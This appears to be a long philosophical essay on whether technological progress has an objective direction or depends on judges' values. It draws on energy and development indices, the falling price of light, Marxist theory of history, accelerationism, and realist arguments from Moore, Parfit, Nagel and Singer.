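# Whether technological progress has an objective direction or depends on the values of those who judge it

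## What it means to say that technology is progressing

Technological progress, in the everyday sense, is the improvement of tools and techniques over time: lamps burn brighter, engines need less coal, and drugs cure infections that used to kill. Historians and engineers can describe much of this without controversy. Controversy starts when someone claims that the world as a whole gets better as the tools do, or that one technological future would be better than another. Philosophers disagree about whether such a claim can be true regardless of what anyone values, or always depends on the values of the person making it. The dispute belongs to metaethics, the branch of philosophy that studies what evaluative claims are and what, if anything, makes them true. It matters in practice because people have to choose among futures very unlike the present, including one in which controllable machines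 would do nearly all the work.

The belief that technology and human welfare advance together is fairly recent. The Finnish philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright (1993), in *The Tree of Knowledge*, observed that neither the Greco-Roman nor the Jewish civilisation held an idea of linear, unbounded progress. In eighteenth-century France, Turgot and the Marquis de Condorcet believed that scientific discovery and political freedom reinforce each other and improve human life over the long run, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Progress*. Condorcet wrote that nature had joined truth, happiness and virtue by an unbreakable chain. He was then hiding from a revolutionary government that wanted to execute him, and he soon died in jail, as Freethink's *How technocracy made us doubt progress* recounts. In the nineteenth century, the railway, the telephone and the light bulb spread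 the belief to ordinary households. World wars, colonial conquest and environmental damage then made it look naive. Walter Benjamin, a German critic writing in 1940, pictured progress as a storm that drives an angel backwards into the future while wreckage piles up in front of him. Theodor Adorno and Max Horkheimer described the rise of modern science and technology as a regression. In roughly the last decade, philosophers have returned to a more modest idea of progress. They hold that it is possible but never guaranteed, has no fixed end point, happens in particular places and domains, and can reverse.

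### Change, direction and progress

Change is any difference between an earlier state and a later one. A direction is a lasting trend in some variable, such as the energy a society uses, whether or not the trend is good. To call a direction progress is to judge that the later states are better than the earlier ones.

The evolutionary biologist Francisco Ayala argued that progress in the history of life has a descriptive element (directional change has taken place) and an evaluative one (the change is an improvement), according to CARTA's *Human Evolution and Progress*, a summary of his argument from a research centre on human origins. A lineage may advance in one attribute while declining in another. Bacteria, for example, can synthesise all their own components, and human beings cannot. *Science and Progress* starts with a plainer example from physics, in which a closed system moves steadily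 from less probable to more probable states. Hardly anyone would call that directional change an improvement.

Von Wright made the same distinction in more general terms. He held that growth, change and development are factual notions, or can be treated as such, whereas progress is "distinctly a value notion". He was criticising Herbert Spencer, the Victorian philosopher who held that a whole is more developed the more it divides into specialised parts and the better those parts work together. Von Wright thought this was about as good an account of development as one could want, but he asked why the more developed whole should be better, and whether the same process might equally well be a decline. Spencer had no doubt that evolution was for the good, but his definition of development does not imply this.

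A history of technology can fully describe how technology changed without settling whether the changes were progress. The historian George Basalla's *The Evolution of Technology* covers the waterwheel, the printing press, the steam engine and the transistor, and explains, without appealing to technological progress, which inventions societies adopt.

The philosopher Rahel Jaeggi (2025) rejects this two-part analysis in *Précis*, a summary of her book on progress and regression. She counts progress among the "thick" concepts, such as cruelty or exploitation, in which neither the description nor the evaluation would mean anything without the other. Her point has some force against anyone who thinks that choosing what to measure involves no values. *Progress toward what?*, a forum post on the study of progress, illustrates this with a proposed measure of living standards that counts electronics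 among people's possessions, which only a society that already thinks electronics belong to a good life would do. Still, two people can agree on every figure for lamps lit and forest cleared over a century and disagree about whether it was a century of progress. As long as that can happen, the trend and the verdict are worth keeping separate, even if ordinary speakers seldom do so.

### Better for what?

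Suppose a workshop wants as much light as it can get from its oil. The old lamp gives ten units of light per cup of oil and the new lamp gives fifteen. The new lamp is progress relative to the workshop's goal, and anyone with a light meter can check this. Even someone who detests lamps and wants every evening to be dark can agree that the new one is the better lamp. Von Wright called such judgements factual because they concern whether one thing serves an end more efficiently than another, not whether the end is worthwhile. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Progress* (2002), the philosopher Ilkka Niiniluoto likewise takes technological progress to be the increased effectiveness of tools and techniques, and treats progress in general as relative to a goal.

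Someone can aim to improve without having an endpoint in mind. A traveller to San Francisco measures progress by the distance that remains, but a pianist who wants to get better and better, in one of Niiniluoto's examples, compares today's playing with last year's and needs no picture of a perfect pianist. Technology mostly progresses in the pianist's way. Jaeggi notes that whoever developed the first punch-card systems did not have a laptop in mind, and that the inventor of the wheel was not trying to build a racing car. But this comparison still needs a standard. The pianist has to know what counts as playing better, and a later machine is an advance on an earlier one only with respect to something they both do.

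Whether a tool works also depends on whose purpose it is judged by. Von Wright's example is modernist architecture, which its admirers called functional. Concentrating offices and banks in a town centre may serve administration and large firms very well, but it raises rents, drives out small shops and pushes residents to the edge of town, from where they may spend hours travelling to work. Calling such a plan functional leaves out whose purpose the planner had in view, and a claim of technological progress can leave out the same thing.

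Judging progress all things considered means asking whether the later state is better once every effect that matters is counted. For the lamp, these effects include the longer evenings of reading, the longer shifts that an employer can now demand, the smoke, and whatever happened to the place the oil came from. *What is progress?*, an essay from The Roots of Progress, a project that promotes the study of material progress, draws a corresponding distinction between progress in capabilities and progress in outcomes. Progress in capabilities means a greater ability to do whatever people decide on, and progress in outcomes means advancement toward what is ultimately good. Energy use and similar yardsticks bear on capabilities. The essay holds that gains in capability do, on the whole and over the long term, bring better outcomes. That view requires both a factual claim about what capabilities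 have led to and a theory of what makes an outcome good, and evidence for the factual claim cannot replace the theory.

The same essay shows how much a judgment about progress depends on the theory behind it. The biologist David Graber valued wild nature for its own sake and ranked it above human happiness. By his standard, nearly everything humans do works against progress, and a better lamp probably makes things worse, even if every measurement of the lamp is accurate.

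### Three meanings of "objective"

People who ask whether technological progress is objective may mean any of three things. They may be asking whether it is measurable, meaning that competent observers who follow the same procedure get the same result. They may be asking whether a claim of progress is true regardless of what anyone wants, values or believes. Or they may only be asking whether everyone agrees with the claim.

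A claim about technology can be measurable, agreed on, or independent of people's attitudes, and it can have some of these properties without the others. "The new lamp gives more light per cup of oil" is measurable and independent of attitudes, but villagers who distrust the meter may not accept it. "Most villagers prefer the new lamp" can also be measured, by a vote, but it is about attitudes and would become false if tastes changed. Every villager might agree that "the village is a better place for having the lamp" without any instrument to confirm it, and their agreement wouldn't show whether the claim is true independently of their preferences. A claim can also be independent of attitudes without being measurable or agreed on. The number of candles that burned in the village on some night in 1750 was either odd or even, whatever anyone thinks, but nobody can now find out which, and there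 is no agreed answer.

Arguments about progress often go wrong by shifting between these meanings. *Francisco J. Ayala* (2024), an article that develops Ayala's ideas, describes the traits in which lineages improve as objective properties, meaning that biologists can measure them. Measuring a trait does not settle whether more of it is better, and the article itself classes Ayala's proposal as a claim about value. When von Wright wrote that only factual judgements are objectively true or false, he meant that whether they are true does not depend on anyone's attitudes. In his view, things get their value from whoever values them, so the only criterion of progress in living conditions is how the people concerned value their own situation.

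Von Wright's criterion is objective in that a survey could measure it, but subjective in that it depends on how people feel about their lives. In *Progress by Enlightenment*, Niiniluoto (2011) found it too easy to satisfy. The citizens of Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* take a drug that keeps them content, and people who lower their aspirations will also report that they are thriving. Niiniluoto pointed out that von Wright, in an earlier book, had wanted standards of welfare to include external conditions as well as feelings.

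Moral realists and anti-realists disagree about whether any value judgement is true independently of the attitudes of judges, where a judge is any person, group or generation whose values rank the alternatives. Realists hold that some value judgements are, so a whole civilisation could be mistaken about whether its technology had made the world better. Anti-realists hold that none are. The extent of agreement about values can't settle the dispute, because universal agreement might reflect a taste that all humans happen to share, and disagreement might mean only that some people are wrong.

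### Ranking whole societies

A betterness ordering ranks possible worlds, or whole societies, from worse to better. If one world is better than a second, and the second is better than a third, then the first must be better than the third. The ordering is complete if it ranks every pair of worlds, either placing one above the other or counting them as equally good, and partial if it leaves some pairs unranked.

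A hypothetical valley has candles, seasonal farm work and a great deal of forest in 1750. By 1850 it has gas lamps and long factory hours, and its owners have cleared most of the trees. By 2000 it has electric light and a short working week, and forest has grown back over some abandoned fields. Ranking the three dates by lighting, by working hours or by forest cover gives a different order each time.

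| | Artificial light | Leisure | Wild land |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1750 | third | second | first |
| 1850 | second | third | third |
| 2000 | first | first | second |

The valley had more light, leisure and forest in 2000 than in 1850, so anyone who cares only about these three things must call the change between those dates an improvement. The other comparisons are harder because they involve trade-offs. Between 1750 and 1850 the valley gained light but lost leisure and forest, and between 1750 and 2000 it gained light and leisure but lost forest. Someone who has no way to weigh light against forest can rank only one of the three pairs of dates, which leaves them with a partial ordering.

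Weighting the standards would fill the gaps in the ordering. If first place earns two points, second place one point and third place none, and the standards count equally, 2000 scores five, 1750 scores three and 1850 scores one. If wild land counts more than three times as much as each of the other standards, 1750 comes first. If light counts more than three times as much instead, 1850 overtakes 1750. No positive weights put 1850 above 2000. Each set of weights produces a complete ordering, but the arithmetic does not determine the weights, or whether the step from third place to second should be worth the same as the step from second to first.

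Actual indices of social progress behave much like the valley. Niiniluoto compared several published around 2010. The United Nations' Human Development Index, which averages health, education and living standards, put Norway first, Finland sixteenth and Zimbabwe last. The Legatum Institute's Prosperity Index had Norway first, Finland third and Zimbabwe last. The Happy Planet Index, which multiplies life satisfaction by life expectancy and divides by ecological footprint, had Costa Rica first, Finland 59th, Norway 86th and Zimbabwe last. Norway ranks above Zimbabwe on all three, but whether it ranks above Finland depends on the index. Critics have said that such indices combine their measures arbitrarily. Niiniluoto answers that each index can show whether a country has progressed by the criteria its users chose, and that in a democracy the choice of criteria belongs to the citizens. That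 is a sensible reply for a government picking an index, but it does not address whether the citizens could choose wrongly.

Being unable to rank two periods is different from judging them equally good. If the valleys of 1750 and 2000 were exactly equally good, one extra hour of leisure a year in 2000 would make 2000 the better of the two. But most people who could not rank the pair before the extra hour still cannot rank it afterwards, so they did not consider the two equal. *On Progress*, by the political theorist Daniel Wilkinson (2025), follows Isaiah Berlin in distinguishing two difficulties. Values are incompatible when more of one means less of another, and incommensurable when no common measure exists for weighing the gain against the loss. Incompatible values could still be traded off using a common measure, but without one, a mixture of gains and losses yields no overall verdict.

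A claim of overall improvement can avoid this problem in two ways, which an earlier Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on progress describes for theories of human well-being. One is to treat well-being as a single value into which every gain and loss can be converted. The other is to accept several incommensurable values but argue that they are in fact connected and rise together, as light, leisure and forest did in the valley after 1850. Condorcet's chain was a claim of the second kind, and cases like the valley before 1850 contradict it.

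Whether an ordering is complete is separate from whether it depends on judges. A realist can hold that the one true ordering is partial, and that there is no fact beyond the list of gains and losses about whether 2000 is better than 1750. An anti-realist can hold that a judge with firm weights has a complete ordering of all three valleys, and that her neighbour has a different but equally complete one.

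## The view that the direction lies in measurable facts

If one measurable quantity settled how far a society had advanced, nobody would have to choose weights for light, leisure and forest. Several writers have looked for such a quantity in energy use, in productive power, or in a society's general ability to get things done. An argument that turns one of these into a standard of progress has four steps:

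1. Some variable, such as energy use per head, has risen over the long run.
2. The rise is no accident, because something in human nature, competition or physics drives it.
3. History therefore has a direction.
4. More of the variable is better, so the direction is progress.

The first three steps are factual claims, and only the last is a value judgement. Several of the people who supply the facts refuse to take that last step.

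### Energy, development and productive power

The American anthropologist Leslie White wrote in *The Science of Culture* (1949) that, other things being equal, culture evolves as people harness more energy per head each year or use it more efficiently. He abbreviated this law as E × T → C, where E is energy per head, T the efficiency of the tools and C the degree of cultural development. Freitas (1979), in *Xenology*, quotes the passage, in which energy carries culture "onward and upward". Calling the change "upward" is a value judgement that does not follow from the formula.

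Another anthropologist, Marshall Sahlins, objected that farming did not raise energy per head, because the human body remained the main source of mechanical power. Whether he was right depends on what one counts as energy. Counting food, firewood and building materials as well as muscle, the historian Ian Morris (2010) estimated in *Social Development* that energy per head in the most developed western societies more than doubled between 9000 and 3000 BCE.

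Nikolai Kardashev, a Soviet astrophysicist, graded civilisations by their total power use in a short 1964 paper. He wanted to know how far a radio signal from another civilisation could travel and how much information it could carry, as New Space Economy recounts, and did not intend a general ranking of civilisations. A Type I civilisation uses about as much power as humanity did in 1964, roughly 4 × 10¹² watts. A Type II civilisation uses the output of its star, and a Type III civilisation that of its galaxy. The astronomer Carl Sagan later made the scale continuous with the formula K = (log₁₀ P − 6) / 10, where P is power in watts, and moved Type I up to 10¹⁶ watts. Humanity in 1964 was Type I by Kardashev's definition and about Type 0.66 by Sagan's. By 2015 it had reached about 0.72 on Sagan's scale.

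Morris wanted to explain why Western states came to dominate the world. He defined social development as a group's ability to master its physical and intellectual environment to get things done, and scored it on four traits: energy capture per head, organisation (for which he used the population of the largest city), war-making capacity and information technology. The society that did best on a trait in 2000 CE gets 250 points for it, and every other society gets points in proportion. Americans in 2000 captured 230,000 kilocalories per person per day and get 250 points, so Britain in 1800, at 38,000 kilocalories, gets about 41. Morris weighted the traits equally because he saw no good reason to weight them differently.

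| Western core | 14,000 BCE | 100 CE | 700 CE | 1800 CE | 1900 CE | 2000 CE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 4.36 | 33.78 | 27.24 | 41.41 | 100.25 | 250.00 |
| Organisation | 0.00 | 9.36 | 1.17 | 8.43 | 61.80 | 156.37 |
| War-making | 0.00 | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.50 | 5.00 | 250.00 |
| Information | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.29 | 3.19 | 250.00 |
| Total | 4.36 | 43.30 | 28.47 | 50.63 | 170.24 | 906.37 |

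The scores are less precise than their decimals imply. Morris calls his war-making figure for 1900 a "guesstimate" and thinks a figure half as large is just as plausible. He also denies that counting is more objective than describing, and claims only that it forces the analyst to state his choices. He insists that the index does not measure moral worth or happiness, although he has argued elsewhere that energy use shapes what people value.

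The philosopher G. A. Cohen used productive power as his variable in a 1978 book reconstructing Marx's theory of history. His Development Thesis is that the productive forces, which are tools, raw materials and human labour with its skills and knowledge, tend to grow in power throughout history. He measured their power by how much of the day remains after producers have done the work needed to maintain themselves. If a farming family needs to work ten hours a day to support itself and better ploughs cut this to six, productive power has risen, whether the family rests for the four hours saved or works them for a landlord.

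### The price of light

Each of these variables combines many things. The economist William Nordhaus studied something much narrower, the cost of artificial light, and his result is one of the clearest known cases of measurable technical progress.

Nordhaus tracked the price of light per lumen-hour instead of the price of candles or lamp oil. A candle gives off 13 lumens, according to the BBC's *Why the falling cost of light matters*, so it takes about 77 hours to produce 1,000 lumen-hours. A 60-watt bulb takes about 70 minutes. HumanProgress' *Lighting Costs Near Nothing Now* lists his efficiency figures in lumens per watt: about 0.06 for a sesame-oil lamp, 0.10 for a candle of spermaceti (a wax from sperm whales), 0.13 for whale oil, 0.25 for an early gas lamp, 2.6 for an electric bulb of 1883, and more than 68 for a compact fluorescent bulb of 1992.

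Nordhaus then converted light into working time. Palaeolithic people worked about 58 hours, mostly gathering wood, to produce 1,000 lumen-hours of light. The American radio programme *Planet Money* reported that a day's work in Babylonian times bought ten minutes of light. Nordhaus told the programme that with kerosene in the nineteenth century, a day's work bought about five hours. By his rough calculation, which the Cato Institute quotes, an hour's work in the 1990s bought 300,000 times as much light as in early Babylonia.

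Official statistics had missed most of this improvement in lighting. Nordhaus (1994), in *Do Real Output and Real Wage Measures Capture Reality?*, found that conventional price indexes overstated the growth in the price of light by a factor of between 900 and 1,600 since the start of the nineteenth century. A statistician who follows the prices of lamps and fuels sees far less improvement than one who follows the price of the light they provide. So even here someone had to decide what lamps are for before measuring progress. That was easy because hardly anyone disputes the answer. A whole society has no such agreed purpose, and an index of its development cannot measure improvement without one.

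### Whether the rise is an accident

Cohen explained the growth of productive power by human nature. People face scarcity, know roughly what they need, and are clever enough to notice when a new tool saves labour, so they tend to adopt better tools and seldom go back to worse ones. He combined this with the Primacy Thesis, which, according to Left Voice's summary, holds that the level of the productive forces explains a society's relations of production, meaning who owns and controls what. Economic arrangements last while they help productive power to grow and give way when they hold it back.

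The political philosopher John Gray replied that Cohen had no mechanism for most of history. Market competition eliminates inefficient producers under capitalism, but nothing like it operated in the old Asian empires or in socialist command economies. Wood, in *Marxism and the Course of History*, quotes Gray's objection and agrees that capitalism is unique in this respect, but notes that Marx had said so first. *Rationality and Class Struggle* adds that a class may stand to gain from better techniques but lack the power to remove the people who block them. A later article, *What is living and what is dead in the marxist theory*, examines two attempts to repair Cohen's theory and concludes that they become plausible only when they turn it into a theory of class struggle. These objections seriously weaken the idea that productive power removes institutions whenever they obstruct it. They are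 less damaging to the modest claim that people rarely give up a useful technique once they have it, which would be enough to produce a slow upward drift.

Effective accelerationism, an online movement that wants technology and markets to grow faster, traces the force behind progress to physics. Two of its founders, Beff Jezos and bayeslord (2022), write in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* that matter in a flow of energy rearranges itself to extract more of that energy. They call this dissipative adaptation, after the physicist Jeremy England. They say the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more free energy, the energy available to do work, and converts it to entropy. They treat evolution and intelligence as special cases of this process and capitalism as a form of intelligence. The movement aims to follow what they call the "will of the universe" by speeding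 up the process.

The physics supports much less than this. *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation*, a forum post, traces the idea to England's paper on the statistical physics of adaptation. The notes themselves appeal to a theorem associated with the physicist Gavin Crooks, which compares the probability of a process with the probability of the same process running backwards:

P(forward) / P(backward) = e^(ΔS/k)

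Here ΔS is the entropy that the process produces and k is Boltzmann's constant. A forest fire produces a lot of entropy, so the ashes will practically never reassemble into trees. But the formula doesn't imply that a forest is more likely to burn than to stand. To compare how likely two futures are, a physicist would also need to know how easily the system can reach each one, and nobody has worked that out for civilisations.

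George Basalla reached the opposite conclusion in his history of technology. He compared artefacts to a branching tree in which each new thing descends from older ones. Inventors produce far more variety than anyone needs, and societies select from it for economic, military or cultural reasons, and sometimes only because of fashion. He used the wheel as an example. Mesoamerican craftsmen put wheels on clay figurines but never built carts, which would have been little use without draught animals. In the Near East, people who had used carts for thousands of years gave them up for camels, which carried goods more cheaply and needed no roads. Basalla considered neither case a failure, because he did not believe that every society ought to advance through the same stages of transport.

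Chance can also determine which branch grows, as the economist W. Brian Arthur showed with models of competing technologies. In a simple one, half of all buyers get a benefit of 10 from engine A and 8 from engine B, and the other half get the reverse. Each earlier sale of an engine adds 1 to its benefit, because parts get cheaper and more mechanics learn to fix it. If the buyers arrive in random order, one engine will eventually lead by three sales. From then on, even buyers who would otherwise prefer the other engine choose the leader, since 8 plus the lead of 3 is 11, which is more than 10. Economists call this path dependence. The engine that wins may be the one with less room for improvement.

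Bostrom (2009), in *The Future of Humanity*, makes a claim that could still be true despite all this, because it concerns broad capabilities rather than particular devices. His technological completion conjecture is that, unless scientific and technological development effectively stops, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. On this view, funding one line of research ahead of another affects the order in which capabilities arrive, but the neglected capability still arrives, either by an indirect route or because general advances in instruments and understanding have made the direct one easy. Bostrom gives two ways in which the conjecture could be false. Some technology might be physically possible but too difficult to develop however long people tried, or people might continue research forever without developing some technology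 that they could have developed.

Morris's figures give this coarse kind of regularity some support. In both of the regions he studied, the first cities grew up when energy capture reached roughly 11,000 to 12,000 kilocalories per person per day. The West reached that level around 3500 to 3000 BCE and the East some 1,500 years later. In both regions, cities of half a million or more became possible at around 27,000 kilocalories. Two regions are a small sample, and they were never wholly isolated from each other. Still, the pattern would be surprising if technology developed entirely at random. Basalla's view of carts is compatible with something like Bostrom's conjecture about capabilities, and the four-step argument depends only on the claim about capabilities.

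### From a trend to a direction

A trend can have a cause and still be temporary. In Morris's figures, the western core's score rose almost without a break for a thousand years, then fell by about a third between 100 and 700 CE. By 1700 it had still not quite regained the Roman level. Bostrom notes that a cyclical history could still include long stretches of steady development. He rejects the cyclical view, partly because the universe has not existed long enough to run through all its possible states. He thinks that human history has "a kind of directionality" because useful knowledge has accumulated from one generation to the next.

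That seems right, but it is a weak conclusion, because history has a direction for every variable with a lasting trend. Energy use per head has risen since the Ice Age, and so has the destructive power of weapons. Calling energy use *the* direction of history means claiming that this trend matters more than the others. Centauri Dreams' *How Far Can Civilization Go?* (2021) explains that people settle on energy use because it is measurable and has risen for centuries, whereas nobody can measure or forecast how far civilisations will go in art or government. Morris similarly left out literature and art because judgements about them vary so much between cultures. These are good reasons to leave art, literature and government out of an index, but they do not show that those things matter less.

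### From "more" to "better"

In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1740), David Hume complained that moral writers move from describing how things are to saying how they ought to be, without explaining the step. Philosophers usually take him to mean that premises that only describe the world cannot logically imply a conclusion about what is good unless a further premise connects the two. In the four-step argument, that further premise is "More of the variable is better." It makes the argument valid, but the evidence for the other steps does not support it, and more data on energy use would not either.

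G. E. Moore made a related criticism of Herbert Spencer in *Principia Ethica* (1903). He thought Spencer slid from "more evolved" to "better" as if they meant the same thing. If they did, it would make no sense to ask whether a more evolved society was a better one, but the question does make sense. Moore added that the survival of the fittest is only the survival of those fittest to survive, who need not be fit for any good purpose. His test has a known weakness, because two terms can differ in meaning and still refer to the same thing. People could sensibly ask whether water was H₂O before chemists discovered that it was. But chemists had evidence for this, and someone who thinks that goodness is the same thing as energy use or productive power needs a comparably strong argument, which White's law does not provide.

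A reader's comment below the accelerationist notes illustrates the objection with a doctor who refuses to treat a woman's cancer, saying that the universe wills her nutrients to return to the soil, and spends the appointment explaining nitrogen cycles. The science may be sound, but it gives her no reason to die. Jezos and bayeslord do value something, the spread of consciousness and intelligence to the stars. That goal may be worthwhile, but it would be just as worthwhile if thermodynamics did not make it more likely. Bostrom avoids the problem by speaking of technological "development" instead of "progress", because greater capability does not by definition make things better.

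### Capability as a means to any end

The best reply to Hume makes no claim about what is good in itself. Capability is useful for almost anything. A doctor, a monk, a conservationist and a general want different things, but each can do more with energy, knowledge and tools than without them, and anyone who has no use for a new capability can leave it alone. Let S be the set of outcomes that a judge can bring about today, and let S′ be a larger set that contains everything in S and more besides. Then, for any way u of scoring outcomes:

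max u over S′ ≥ max u over S

The best outcome in the larger set is at least as good as the best in the smaller one, because every outcome in the smaller set is still available. This holds for every possible u, including the monk's and the general's. If more capability is better by everyone's standards, the judgment does not depend on whose standards one uses, and realists and anti-realists can equally accept it. John Rawls similarly argued that rational people want certain "primary goods", such as income and liberties, whatever else they want, though agreement on such goods also has its limits. On this argument, even David Graber, who ranked wild nature above human happiness, should want more capability, because with enough of it he could restore the forests.

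The reasoning holds when a single judge chooses the outcome and new options leave the old ones intact. It gives only a partial ordering, because a society that gains antibiotics but forgets how to navigate by the stars has gained some options and lost others. The bigger problem is that no single judge chooses what a civilisation does with its capabilities.

Weapons can add to a society's capability and still leave it worse off by its own standards. War-making capacity in Morris's western core went from 5 points in 1900 to 250 in 2000, about a third of the index's gain over the century. Between 1942 and 1945 the US Eighth Air Force dropped the equivalent of 700,000 tons of TNT on Germany. In 1961 the Soviet Union tested a single bomb with a yield of at least 50 million tons. Suppose that two rival valleys can each build a weapon of this kind. Each would most like to be the only one armed,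 then for neither to be armed, then for both to be, and would least like to be the only one unarmed. Whatever its rival does, each valley does better by arming, so both arm. Both then have more capability than before, though each would have preferred that neither was armed.

The same stock of weapons could accompany a long peace or a war that kills everyone in both valleys. Someone who measures progress by capability might answer that mutual fear keeps the peace, so the armed valleys are better off. That may be true, but it relies on a claim about how frightened people behave.

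Conflicting ends cause trouble even without weapons. One farmer wants to clear a hillside for wheat, and her neighbour wants to keep it wild. Both can buy a machine that fells trees ten times as fast, but it does the neighbour no good, because an old forest felled in days takes centuries to regrow. By his values the valley was better before the machine arrived. He has reason to want more capability for himself and for people who share his ends, but he has reason to want more of it in the valley as a whole only if he expects the others to use it in ways he can accept.

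He can usually expect that with lamps and medicines, so the all-purpose argument seems convincing when those are the examples. Growth can also ease some conflicts. If better seed doubles the harvest, the farmer might grow the same amount of wheat on half the land and leave the rest to the wolves. But she would have to agree to this and keep her word, and if her neighbour values having the whole hillside left wild, any field on it is a loss to him.

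## The view that some worlds are better whatever anyone thinks

The farmer and her neighbour want different things from the same hillside. On a realist view, one of them may be right about which version of the valley would be better, and would still be right if everyone else disagreed.

### What realists claim

The philosopher Street (2006) rejects realism in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*. She defines it as the view that some value judgements are true independently of all evaluative attitudes, including desires, feelings of approval, considered judgements and any attitudes people would have after reflection. Suppose the farmer is proud of her wheat field but would regret it if she knew more about forests and thought harder about what she values. Someone who calls her mistaken for that reason alone is still an anti-realist by Street's definition, because the standard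 is what the farmer herself would think. A realist holds that she could still be wrong even after learning everything and reflecting for as long as she liked.

Realists can allow attitudes to matter in another way. In Street's example, whether Hitler was morally depraved depends partly on what he valued. If he had valued peace and human rights, he would not have been depraved. Realists deny only that his depravity depends on what anyone, Hitler included, thinks of people with the values he actually had. Similarly, a realist may believe that one world is better than another solely because its inhabitants are happier. Happiness is a state of mind, but on this view happier worlds would be better even if everyone came to despise happiness.

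Even if some worlds are objectively better than others, history need not be moving towards them. Hegel thought that a logic within history drove humanity towards freedom. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns against confusing his view with moral realism, on which moral truths set fixed goals for action but do not by themselves move people towards those goals. People have to discover the truths and act on them, and they can fail at both. A realist can therefore consistently believe that most technological change so far has made the world worse.

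### Two worlds that nobody sees

In *Hedonism*, a chapter of *Principia Ethica*, G. E. Moore tested whether value depends on anyone's experience. Henry Sidgwick had written that nobody would think it rational to produce beauty in nature if no human being could ever contemplate it. Moore disagreed, and asked his readers to imagine an exceedingly beautiful world, with mountains, rivers, sunsets and stars in perfect proportion, and then the ugliest world they could conceive, a single heap of filth. No human being has ever seen either world or ever could. Moore thought it would still be better for the beautiful world to exist, and that anyone able to produce one or the other ought to choose the beautiful one.

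Moore admitted that nobody was ever likely to face this choice. Real choices affect conscious beings, and he thought some of those effects always matter more than the existence of mere beauty. Later in the same book he judged the value of unseen beauty negligible beside the value of people enjoying it. By the time of his *Ethics* (1912), he doubted that anything could be good in itself unless it contained some feeling.

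The example gives realism less support than it seems to. Moore and Sidgwick disagreed about which things are good, but both were realists, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy* (2005) describes their metaethics as close. An anti-realist can also prefer the beautiful world, since people often want things they will never see, such as the prosperity of their great-grandchildren. And readers have to picture the two worlds to compare them, which brings back the spectator Moore excluded. The example is good evidence that many people value beauty for its own sake, but it doesn't show whether someone who didn't would be making a mistake.

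### Agony and the burn ward

Pain is a better case for the realist, because it is much harder to believe that its badness is a matter of taste. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) described a man who cares about his own future pain in the ordinary way, unless it will occur on a Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday. He knows that the agony will hurt as much as on any other day, and that he will hate it when Tuesday comes. He has made no factual error, and his choice satisfies the desires he has when he makes it, yet he seems to be choosing very badly.

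In *On What Matters* (2011), Parfit used a related case against subjectivism about reasons. Edward, who discusses the argument in a short paper, describes subjectivism as the position that people have reason only to satisfy their present desires. The argument is brief:

1. Someone who does not care about future agony still has a reason now to avoid it.
2. If subjectivism is true, this person has no such reason.
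3. So subjectivism is false.

Sobel (2011), in *Parfit's Case against Subjectivism*, accepts the first premise but thinks that subjectivists can explain it. The man will want the agony to stop while he is feeling it, and a subjectivist can hold that this future desire on Tuesday gives him a reason on Monday. This reply escapes the argument, but the subjectivist then has to say why the man's later desires should count for him on Monday, when he does not care about them. Answering that they just do sounds very like making a claim about reasons that is true whatever he wants.

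The man's reason to avoid his own agony does not by itself give us a reason to think that a world with less agony is better. Nagel (2024) supplies the missing step in *The Limits of Objectivity*, the text of lectures he gave in 1979. He calls a reason agent-relative if its general form refers to the person who has it ("this would be in *my* interest") and agent-neutral if it does not ("this would reduce the amount of misery"). He then imagines a hospital patient with severe burns who understands why his own pain gives him a reason to take a painkiller, and why the man groaning in the next bed has the same kind of reason. The patient asks why the other man's pain should give *him* any reason to want that man to have a painkiller.

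Nagel thinks the question is crazy, because the neighbour's pain is just as awful as the patient's own. If pain were bad only for the person who feels it, Nagel would have to believe that he has a reason to take an aspirin for his headache but that there is no reason for him to have one. He concludes that pain is bad no matter who feels it, so anyone has a reason to want it to stop. He admits that he finds this self-evident and has nothing more certain to support it with, so he puts the burden of proof on people who deny it.

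On this view, one world can be defined as better than another if everyone, whatever their position or interests, has more reason to want it to exist. A drug that halves the pain of a common disease then improves the world in at least one respect, and a person indifferent to the patients is overlooking a reason that applies to her.

This conclusion does not establish full realism, because a reason can apply to everybody without being independent of everybody's attitudes. Christine Korsgaard, who examines Nagel's move from what is good for a person to what is good absolutely, thinks that neutral values could be values people share through their relations with one another. On her alternative, the burn patient has a reason to care about his neighbour, but that reason comes from what people can ask of each other and would not exist without people.

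### Impartial reasoning and moral discovery

If such truths exist, realists need to explain how people discover them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Peter Singer thinks people do so by reasoning. He holds that the objective moral truth is to maximise overall well-being while giving equal consideration to everyone's interests. People can recognise this if they reason consistently and set aside custom, unruly feelings and loyalty to their own group. Someone who expects others to take his pain seriously has to give a reason, and if his reason is "because it is mine", a stranger could give the same one. Singer credits such reasoning with much of the actual move away from feudalism, racism and sexism, and towards aid for the distant poor and concern for animals. He thinks it did this despite people's evolved tendencies.

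Consistency alone does not establish the impartial benevolence that Singer argues for. "Everyone should put their own children first" is agent-relative by Nagel's definitions, but it applies equally to everybody, and a parent can accept it without contradiction while ignoring a stranger's child. Singer needs the further claim that a stranger's suffering matters just as much in itself, which Nagel defends with the burn ward example and says cannot be proved by logic. If Singer is right, though, worlds can be ranked. Light, leisure and forest would count only for their effects on creatures that can feel, and would be weighted by the size of those effects, so Moore's beautiful world and his foul one would be equally good.

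Nagel's more recent book, *Moral Feelings, Moral Reality, and Moral Progress* (2023), describes two ways moral views can improve. Sometimes people discover a reason that had always existed. Cottingham's review of the book, *Thomas Nagel, Moral Feelings, Moral Reality, and Moral Progress*, reports Nagel's view that slavery was always wrong and that the ancient Greeks could have seen this, because it is hard to believe they did not sense something sickening about it. Other improvements depend on history. Nagel argues that nobody in the pre-modern world could have grasped the reasons for a right to free expression, because nobody yet had the idea that a government's legitimacy rests on consent. He does not regard moral progress as the gradual application of one timeless principle such as Singer's, and thinks it would be a loss if it were.

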